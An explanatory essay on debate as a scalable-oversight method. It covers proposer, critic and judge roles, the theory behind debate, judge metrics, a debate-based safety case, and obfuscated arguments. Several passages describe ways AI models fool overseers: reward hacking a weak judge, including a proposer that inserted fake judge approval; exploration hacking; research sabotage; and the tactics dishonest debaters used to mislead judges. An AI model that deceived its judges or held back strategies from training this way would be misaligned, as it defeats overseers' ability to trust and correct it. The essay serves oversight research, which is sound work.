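# How robust debate is as oversight when the proposer is a trained model

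## The proposer, the critic and the judge

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that are better at a task than whoever supervises them. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. A second model, the critic, looks for flaws in the answer. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer reliably check on their own.

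The usual practice is to rate a model's outputs and train the model toward higher ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the rater is a model. In both cases, the training can only be as good as the rater's ability to tell sound work from unsound. Debate is meant to improve that ability by rewarding a second model for finding faults.

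### One exchange from start to finish

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes several exchanges from training runs at Google DeepMind. One starts from a competition problem about three positive numbers x, y and z. The first sum, E = x/y + y/z + z/x, and the second, y/x + z/y + x/z, add up to 8, and the problem asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The product equals E(8 − E), so it is smallest when E is as far from 4 as it can be.

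The proposer correctly treated the three ratios in E as the roots of a cubic equation. A cubic with three real roots has a derivative with real roots, and that condition forces E to be at least about 3.62. The proposer took 3.62 as the smallest value of E, substituted it, and answered (11√105 − 81)/2, or about 15.86. This step is plausible but wrong, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. When E equals 3.62, the cubic has only one real root, so no three positive numbers produce that value. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, which is so close to the proposed answer that the answer's size doesn't reveal the error.

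The critic had a limit of 100 words and used them to point to one step, that the value 3.62 is unattainable because the cubic has a single real root there.

The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then tried several inequalities, started on a formula for the cubic's discriminant, dropped it as too complicated, and never found the right minimum. It did check the critic's claim, however. At 3.62 the cubic could have three real roots only if all three were equal, which would require E to be exactly 3. The judge ruled for the critic. The method depends on the judge being able to test a specific objection to a solution even when it can't solve the problem itself.

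The ruling then becomes a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues sample the judge eight times on each exchange. If a fraction r of the votes goes to the proposer, the proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. For example, a proposer that wins six of the eight votes receives 0.75, and the critic receives 0.25. A learning algorithm then makes replies with higher rewards more likely. A single model plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both, while the judge stays fixed. The researchers have an answer key but use it only to measure the results. The reward comes from the judge's votes, with two exceptions. A critique that runs over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a reply whose hidden reasoning is not in the required format scores −1, whatever the judge decided.

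### Where the idea came from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them said the most useful true things. One agent's win is the other's loss. Copies of one model learn the game by self-play, as Go programs do, so each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. The debates are needed only in training, and afterwards the model can simply answer. The researchers supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, but regarded its success with real people and real models as an open empirical question. In a shorter public account, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI acknowledged that humans might be poor judges and that self-play was not guaranteed to arrive at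 correct statements.

### What changes when the proposer learns

Many debate experiments involve no training. Researchers prompt finished models to argue and count how often the judge gets the answer right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) both report experiments of this kind. The debaters in such experiments were never trained to persuade the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues add that RLHF had already pushed their debaters toward honesty, which may have made them worse at arguing for false answers.

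The judge's past verdicts shape a trained proposer's answers. Suppose a judge misses sign errors in long calculations but catches them in short ones. An untrained proposer makes both mistakes, at rates that don't depend on which ones the judge misses. During training, a long calculation with a wrong sign earns full reward and a short one earns nothing, so the proposer's mistakes shift toward those the judge misses. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The judge's error rate on flawed answers rises even though its ability hasn't declined, because more of those answers contain mistakes it misses. Gaining reward in this way, without doing the task better, is called reward hacking. In one transcript from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a proposer trained without a critic filled its solution with imagined remarks from the judge approving a wrong answer, and the real judge accepted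 it.

So a judge's accuracy on an untrained proposer is only a starting value, and it is probably higher than the accuracy after training. But training also teaches the proposer to solve more problems, which raises accuracy, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

Best-of-N sampling is an easier substitute for training, in which researchers draw N versions of a speech and keep the one that scores as most persuasive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set N to 16, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues set it to 4. This method applies some of the same pressure toward persuasion as training, but the selected speech is always one that the untrained model might have made anyway.

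### Three capability gaps

Debate with a proposer, a critic and a judge has three gaps in ability, one between each pair, and each matters for a different reason. Papers on debate often describe only one, between strong debaters and a weak judge.

This kind of oversight is needed because of the gap in ability between proposer and judge. Elasky and colleagues measured that gap by having each model solve the tasks alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems the gap was much smaller, at 73.7% against 65.2% for one pair of Qwen models. The gap can also open during an experiment. In the mathematics runs of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge solved about 66% of the problems alone, and the proposer started slightly below that but soon passed it.

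Whether anyone in the debate can find a flaw depends on how much stronger the proposer is than the critic. Irving and colleagues said explicitly that debate relies on roughly equal opponents, since a much stronger proposer might lie in ways the critic could not refute. Their remedy was to use the same weights for both sides. The same model can still perform somewhat differently in the two roles, because producing an answer and checking one are different tasks. The models in Elasky and colleagues' experiments solved 60 to 74% of the problems themselves but classified 76 to 91% of answers correctly as verifiers, though guessing already does fairly well on that second task.

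How much a critic can help a judge depends on how much better the critic is at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the critic is no better at this than the judge, the judge has little to gain from listening to it, even if the judge is far weaker than the proposer. Elasky and colleagues measure the gap between critic and judge by having both sort the same answers and comparing their scores.

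Most experiments vary the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues kept Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater in their main experiments and used four judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 itself. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also changes the judge while keeping the same debaters, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human judges with weaker language models.

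When one model plays both proposer and critic, using a weaker judge widens the proposer's and the critic's leads over the judge but leaves the gap between proposer and critic unchanged. A result about weak judges alone therefore cannot show which of the two leads mattered, or what happens when the critic is weaker than the proposer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did set five debaters of unequal strength against one another, in 512 pairings, but they used the results to rate each debater's persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess. Evidence about critics weaker than their proposers is therefore thin.

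### Who picks the side

Experiments also differ in who decides what the proposer argues for, and in what the second model may do about it.

| Format | Who picks the proposer's answer | What the second model does |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 game | The proposer | Picks its own answer, possibly the same one |
| Assigned-side debate | The experimenter | Defends the opposite answer |
| Debate with a critic that must attack | The proposer | Argues against the answer, right or wrong |
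| Debate with a critic free to agree | The proposer | Endorses the answer or disputes it |
| Consultancy | The experimenter | There is none |
| Open consultancy | The proposer | There is none |

Assigning each of two debaters a different candidate answer is convenient because every debate then contains exactly one wrong position, and the judge's score is easy to compare with the 50% that guessing would give. Irving and colleagues assigned one honest player and one liar in their experiments, although the game they proposed doesn't require anyone to lie. But assigned sides don't reproduce how a proposer behaves in training, where it chooses its own answers and its mistakes will be ones it finds plausible.

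Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore introduced "open debate", in which the proposer defends the answer it would have given anyway and the critic must argue the other side. They tested this by reusing existing debates in which a debater's assigned answer matched the model's own choice. That choice was correct in 71 to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task, so the critic usually had to argue against a correct answer, as would any critic required to oppose a competent proposer.

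Once training starts, a critic's instructions do not determine which debate format it follows. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained critics under two sets of instructions. Under the "Honest Broker" set, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and under the other it was never to suggest that a solution was right. Both critics received a reward of 1 − r, so only rejections were rewarded, and by the end of training both attacked in the same way. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the critic records whether it agrees with the proposer before any speeches begin, and the two can both win or both lose. Their models were not trained, so the experiments do not show how candid such a critic would remain once a reward depended on its verdicts.

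Consultancy is the one-sided baseline, in which a single model argues for an answer and no critic replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the idea to a 2023 paper by Michael and colleagues, in which a weaker judge could also question the consultant. Usually, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes the judge's task hard because the case sounds confident whether or not the answer is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy was 51.25% before a consultancy and 48.75% after it, a difference well within noise. Debate needs to do very little to beat that baseline, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison.

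Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued for letting the consultant choose which side to argue. He held that even a model that might be scheming against its overseers could safely do so, provided that training pushed it to be as convincing as possible. Open consultancy is also the fairer baseline because it resembles ordinary RLAIF, in which a model answers and makes its case, and a judge scores it. Beating consultancy is therefore a more meaningful result for debate when the consultancy is open. But open consultancy has an obvious weakness: Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that their judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. The strictest comparison also removes the advocacy and shows the judge only the proposer's solution.

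### What the judge can see

In 2018 no model was far enough ahead of people to test debate directly, so Irving and colleagues proposed a stand-in that gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater committed to their claims and then took turns choosing the pixels.

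Later work applied the same device to text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long stories, and let only the debaters, not the judge, read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran tasks of this kind, which they call extractive, with a tool that checked whether quoted passages appeared in the text. They also ran closed tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

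In extractive tasks, where the judge can't see the source text, a debater can help merely by quoting the decisive line. In closed tasks the judge already has the whole problem, so the critic must help it reason. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that every judge did best on the extractive tasks when it could read the article itself, so debate there was recovering part of the information the experiment had withheld. The closed tasks are closer to the case of a proposer that reasons better than its overseer, so a gain on hidden text should count for less.

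### Two errors and how to count them

A judge can go wrong by accepting a flawed answer or by rejecting a sound one. The second error often follows a spurious critique, an objection that names a flaw which is absent or does not matter. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues give an example of a spurious critique that did not mislead the judge. The proposer had correctly found the two values of x that put three logarithms in geometric sequence. The critic claimed that it had mishandled the case where the first term is zero, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

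Elasky and colleagues regard accepting flawed answers as the more damaging error in training, because it rewards the proposer for bad reasoning, whereas a wrongly rejected answer only goes unrewarded. That seems right for occasional rejections, but it is less reassuring when a critic is rewarded for rejections and can learn to produce them. These experiments also score only final answers against a key, so a right answer reached by a bad argument counts as sound.

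Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 flawed, and the judge accepts 54 of the correct ones and 20 of the flawed ones. *Proposer accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct, is 60%. *Judge accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are right, is 74%, because the judge correctly accepts 54 answers and correctly rejects 20. The proposer's *win rate*, the share of answers the judge accepts, is also 74%. The two figures match only because the judge accepts exactly half of the flawed answers.

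*Macro-F1* scores the judge on correct and flawed answers separately and averages the results. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of the 74 accepted answers 54 were correct (precision 0.73), and the judge accepted 54 of the 60 correct answers (recall 0.90), which gives an F1 of 0.81. Of the 26 rejected answers 20 were flawed (0.77), but the judge rejected only 20 of 40 flawed answers (0.50), for an F1 of 0.61. The average is 0.71. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) puts all four counts into one formula. Write TP for correct answers accepted, TN for flawed answers rejected, FP for flawed answers accepted and FN for correct answers rejected:

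MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 means the judge is perfect. Here it is (54·20 − 20·6) / √(74·60·40·26), or about 0.45.

The reason for preferring these two measures to plain accuracy shows when the invented case changes a little.

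| | Judge above | Stricter judge | Judge that accepts everything | Judge above, better proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 72 of 80 |
| Flawed answers accepted | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 20 |
| Judge accuracy | 74% | 74% | 60% | 82% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0 (by convention) | 0.42 |
| Proposer win rate | 74% | 50% | 100% | 82% |

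The stricter judge is as accurate as the first but accepts one in five flawed answers instead of one in two. The judge in the last column, like the first, accepts nine in ten correct answers and half the flawed ones. Its accuracy is eight points higher only because the proposer makes fewer mistakes. Macro-F1 and MCC hardly change, which is why Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report MCC. Neither metric replaces a direct count of the flawed answers the judge accepts.

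Training optimizes only the proposer's win rate. If the proposer's accuracy rises too, it is learning the task from the judge's verdicts. If accuracy falls while the win rate rises, the proposer is being rewarded for the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues track the judge's MCC to detect this and count a steady fall as reward hacking.

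## The argument that honest answers win, premise by premise

Training reinforces whatever wins, so debate improves a proposer only if sound answers win more often than flawed ones. Irving and colleagues rested their case for this on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The claim can be broken into five premises, any of which can fail while the rest hold:

1. A flawed answer contains a flaw that someone could point to, in a form small enough to check.
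2. The critic can find that flaw.
3. The judge recognizes the flaw once the critic has shown it.
4. False objections to a sound answer fail.
5. Training brings both models close to the best play the game allows.

In the exchange about the three positive numbers, the error was in a single step, the critic found it, and the judge could check the roots of a cubic. If the proposer had been right, the outcome would have depended on the judge recognizing that an objection was false. The premise about training concerns the models rather than any single exchange, because a game in which honesty is the best strategy is of little use if training never leads the models to that strategy.

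A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hoped their claim would mean that both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every such equilibrium, and that self-play would settle near one. But they also warned that models that had become honest might lose the ability to rebut lies, and then lose to the next dishonest variant that training produced.

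### How a dispute narrows to one check

To see how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a proposer supplies a solution x for H to check, H can answer the questions in NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. If a critic can then reply, the proposer wins if it has some x that H accepts whatever reply y the critic gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question.

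Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the result by counting primes. In a small version of their example, the proposer claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The proposer must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the critic picks the half whose count it disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

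| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Its counts for the two halves | What the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge only checks that each pair of halves adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime, so it never has to count primes. Wherever the proposer puts the extra prime, a false total leaves at least one half with a false count. A truthful proposer is safe from a lying critic, because every half the critic could choose has the right count. The range below 16 takes four halvings, and the range of numbers up to 100 bits long, about 10³⁰ of them, takes only 100.

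The critic's job is much harder, because at every stage it has to know which half is false. To know that, it has to be able to count the primes itself. For numbers of n bits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, so the critic can find the flaw. It also assumes that the judge, H, makes no mistakes, so H recognizes the flaw. Irving and colleagues did not expect real learning systems to reach all of PSPACE, but the theorem does establish that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor.

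### Asking less of the honest side

A critic with unlimited computation is a poor model of a real one if lies take little computation to make and a lot to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the honest debater to little more work than solving the problem directly would take, and the judge to far less. The honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited computation, so the theorem covers a critic with much less computing power than the proposer.

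In the simplest protocol, the proposer writes out its whole computation, the critic names one step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, each debater's work grows as T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no company could pay experts to read every draft in full. A human rater would read only the disputed passage.

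This protocol relies on cross-examination, in which participants can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. A liar's copies have to give consistent answers without knowing what the other copies were asked. Making such a copy of a language model only requires running the model again with the earlier messages removed. Without cross-examination, the debaters have to use repeated halving instead, and the judge's work grows with the memory the computation uses.

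Two debaters are needed because human judgment is a black box. Classical theorems show that a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but they don't hold when the computation calls a procedure whose code nobody has. Competition between two provers makes checking possible in that case. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since presented single-prover protocols for computations of this kind, so competition may not be the only solution.

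The theorem's main condition is that the proposer can write out its reasoning in steps that a person, given enough time, could check from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the proposer supply the solution together with its justification, so the critic only has to check the justification and doesn't need to be able to find the solution. That helps a weaker critic a great deal. But the theorem doesn't cover a proposer that reaches its answer by trained intuition, with no chain of checkable steps. Giving both sides unlimited computation would not solve this, because it would allow obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments that the honest side can't feasibly refute.

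### When human judgments are uncertain

People often disagree about whether a step is acceptable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a human judgment as a random draw that comes out yes with some probability. The debate then goes through the computation one step at a time:

1. The proposer states the probability p̂ that a human would say yes at this step, given everything so far.
2. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole part, so neither side can steer the result as long as the other's number is random.
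3. If the result is at most p̂, the step comes out as yes, and otherwise as no.
4. The critic lets the step stand, or stops the debate and challenges p̂.
5. After a challenge, the judge collects r fresh human judgments on that step. If the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, the critic wins, and otherwise the proposer does. If the critic never challenges, the outcome of the last step decides the debate.

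The constants are d = ⌈150K⌉, which means 150K rounded up, and r = 192 d² log 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review should exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proposer excludes one study and claims that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If the critic challenges this claim, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

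K measures how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in human judgment. If no judgment's probability moves by more than δ, the probability of the final answer moves by less than Kδ. When a plan's chance of a yes is the average of many separate judgments, K is about 1. But K can be as large as the number of steps, and then a proposer can cheat without making any single error large enough to catch. Suppose a plan passes only if raters approve all of its 1,000 steps, and the true approval rate is 99.8% per step. The plan then has a 13.5% chance of passing. A proposer that claims 99.95% for every step is off by only 0.15 percentage points each time, but the calculated chance rises to 61%. So for uncertain judgments, the premise that a flawed answer has a flaw that can be located depends on K being small.

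With K = 1, d is 150 and the judge's threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The logarithm in r has to be the natural one, because the proof needs e^(−log 100) to equal 1/100. That gives

r = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

human judgments on one disputed step. Nobody would collect that many, but much of the number comes from the method of proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, brings it down to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the theorem with different constants, and they advise readers in doubt to trust that version. The growth with K matters more than the constant. Because r rises with the square of K, a plan with K = 10 needs about 2 billion judgments by the printed formula. The judge saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

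The margins also protect an honest proposer from false challenges. The proposer's stated probability is almost always within 1/(8d) of the true probability, and the judge's sample estimate is within 1/(8d) at least 98% of the time. When both are, their combined error is below the judge's threshold and the challenge fails. An honest critic challenges only when its own estimate differs from the proposer's by at least 1/(2d). Over a whole debate, an honest proposer with a correct claim is guaranteed to win at least three times in five, while a proposer with a false claim wins at most two times in five. Repeating the debate widens this gap. For example, a proposer that wins 60% of single debates will win the majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

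Two of the theorem's assumptions look strong for real models. The debaters don't poll anyone during the debate, so they must predict human judgments from what they learned in training. At K = 1, the honest proposer's predictions must be within a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the models. The theorem also defines correctness by human judgment, so if most raters share a mistake, the protocol reproduces it. The paper leaves open what happens when people are reliably wrong about some questions.

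### How little the judge has to read

Even easy judgments take up scarce human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this demand by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge must look at to decide a debate correctly.

Their basic protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's address, which takes log₂ of the number of gates in bits, plus three bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

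The same method works on the judge's own checking procedure. The proposer carries out the check in the judge's place, writing out every step, and the critic points to an error. This leads to the main theorem, that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly the ones a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't do much better. With ℓ yes-or-no queries it can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, it needs at least about log₂ n queries. Choosing queries at random could save at most about three.

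Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower bound. Their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that does the checking, and it would be 63 if that size grew as the cube of the input's length. That is still a tiny fraction of the input. Nearly all of the 63 bits spell out the address that the critic supplies, so the judge can read so little only because the critic has already searched the whole transcript. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation. The researchers list as open problems whether the figure holds for limited debaters or for actual language models.

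### What each theorem assumes

| Premise | Optimal play (2018) | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Query complexity (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw can be located | A false claim always splits into parts, one of them false | The argument consists of checkable steps, and K is small if judgments are uncertain | A wrong output means that some gate is wrong |
| The critic can find it | Unlimited computation | Enough computation to redo every step, and accurate predictions of human judgment | Unlimited computation |
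| The judge recognizes it | The judge is an algorithm that makes no errors | Human judgment is correct by definition | The judge knows the circuit and reads bits correctly |
| False objections fail | Follows, because true claims pass every check | Follows, with at least 98% probability when judgments are uncertain | Follows, because a correct gate passes the check |
| Training finds near-best play | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

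None of the theorems covers training. The 2023 result shows that the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that wins more often than not and doesn't take too long to compute. That is a reason to train by self-play, but a learning algorithm may not find a good strategy even if one exists, a problem that learnability theory addresses. Current models may also be unable to play the longer games. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models reasoning against each other lose accuracy after a couple of turns. Counting primes of up to 100 bits would take 100 rounds.

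In the theorems, false objections also don't mislead the judge, because it checks the disputed step exactly or takes a very large sample. A language model that reads a critique and forms an impression does neither.

### When the premises hold only some of the time

With real models, each premise holds only some of the time, and an invented example shows how the rates combine. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of sound answers and 80% of flawed ones. A proposer rewarded for acceptance then has only a small incentive to be right, because a sound answer is 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a flawed one.

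If we add a critic that finds the flaw in half of the flawed answers, and the judge heeds it in 70% of those cases, valid critiques defeat 35% of flawed answers. The judge accepts 80% of the other 65%, as before, so 52% of all flawed answers survive.

The critic also attacks sound answers. If the judge believes 20% of these spurious critiques, it rejects the answers they target and accepts 90% of the rest, so 72% of sound answers pass. This widens the advantage of sound answers over flawed ones to 20 percentage points. But if the judge believes half of the spurious critiques, only 45% of sound answers pass, and the proposer does better with flawed answers.

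| | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| Critic added, judge believes 20% of spurious critiques | 72% | 52% | +20 points |
| Critic added, judge believes 50% of spurious critiques | 45% | 52% | −7 points |
| As in the second row, but the critic finds only one flaw in ten | 72% | 74% | −2 points |

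In general, let *a* and *b* be the shares of sound and flawed answers that the judge accepts alone. Let *f* be the share of flaws the critic finds, *h* the share of those findings the judge heeds, and *s* the share of spurious critiques it believes. The advantage of being right is then

a(1 − s) − b(1 − fh).

With the other numbers fixed as above, the advantage is smaller than it was without a critic once the judge believes more than 31% of spurious critiques, and it disappears at about 42%. Counting accepted flawed answers would not reveal this. In the third row, the judge accepts 52% of flawed answers instead of 80%, which looks like an improvement even though the reward now favors flawed answers.

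The last row of the table shows what could happen as training shifts the proposer's mistakes toward those the critic misses. If the critic finds fewer than one in seven flaws, flawed answers earn more reward than sound ones, even though the judge is no easier to fool than before. For debate to keep working, the critic has to improve fast enough to offset that shift.

### From a good game to a safe system

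Even if honest answers did win, a developer would have to show more before relying on a system trained this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that would involve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours on each question and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter.

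The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The claim that training reaches equilibrium is a more demanding version of the premise about training. Rewards may have stopped rising only because the models have settled into a habit. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might know a decisive counterargument and never use it. The case therefore needs evidence that the models haven't left high-reward strategies untried. One idea is to freeze the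 proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the proposer had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this robustly.

The second claim, that the game rewards correct answers, can't be tested against an answer key because none exists for such work. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine an enormous computation, M, that generates every possible argument and counterargument and has a human judge each line of dispute. A real debate follows only one of those lines. The developer must show that debate reaches nearly the same results as M and that M would be right. Showing the first requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments lose, and the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which was designed for that purpose. M must also be stable, meaning that its results don't change when the probabilities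 fed into it change slightly. K plays a similar role in the 2023 theorem.

M could also be wrong. Random mistakes by human judges should cancel out over training, but shared biases won't. A false argument might use one word in two senses in different places, and judges who see only the last point in dispute wouldn't notice. Some true claims may have no step-by-step defense. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running. A correct verdict also doesn't settle everything a transcript conveys to its reader, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

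To keep the error rate down during use, the developers would go on running debates and retraining the model on every answer and action. An agent that had only pretended to be honest in training would then face the same pressure as before. But retraining happens only after the model has acted, so the method suits only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next update.

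The claim about outcomes is strict because Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error, as if the agent had planned them together. If the error limit is 1% and the agent takes 10,000 actions before a reset, the developer has to show that no set of 100 actions, however well coordinated, could cause unacceptable harm. This is why the sketch relies heavily on the offline datacenter and the regular resets. Buhl and colleagues don't believe anyone could make a strong case of this kind today, though they expect better techniques to strengthen it.

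### Irving and Yudkowsky on the difficulty of the problem

Researchers disagree sharply about whether anyone can close gaps like these. In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, Irving, now chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) contains the text of the debate. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

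Irving told 80,000 Hours that no scalable oversight method in use definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove one would work even in a toy model of a superintelligent system. He also distrusts the reassuring evidence from current models, because those models are still below human level in many ways and he expects their behavior to change as they pass it. He hopes researchers can recreate the obstacles in advance, in mathematics and in small experiments, and show AI companies which training methods fail and which succeed. The theorems about debate are early work of that kind.

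Such progress would only partly count against Yudkowsky's view, because his claim is about institutions. Even if someone proved that a debate protocol works under realistic conditions, companies would still have to adopt it, pay for the human judgments it needs, and keep their systems within the proof's conditions.

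## Flawed arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, the critic always knew which half of the range held the false count, because the theorem assumes a critic with unlimited computation. A real critic can be sure that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are faulty and neither side knows which.

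### How human debaters ran into the problem

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were meant to know too little physics to solve the problems alone. After poor results with inattentive online workers, the researchers accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and missed at least one easy physics question.

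Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules each time.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule added in response |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together suggested something false | The debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
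| Changed the meaning of an ambiguous statement later on | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds |
| Claimed near-certainty for things that were only likely | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |
| Raised the same question again and again | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of the score |

A person can't be copied, so a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds answered the questions instead. The scoring rule was needed because debaters gain by exaggerating when only winning counts. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the exaggerated figure looks better 98 times out of 100.

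None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which a debater can make with a simple procedure. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim, argues that the subclaim implies the answer, and then defends both statements in the same way. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the answer, without needing to know which assumptions are false.

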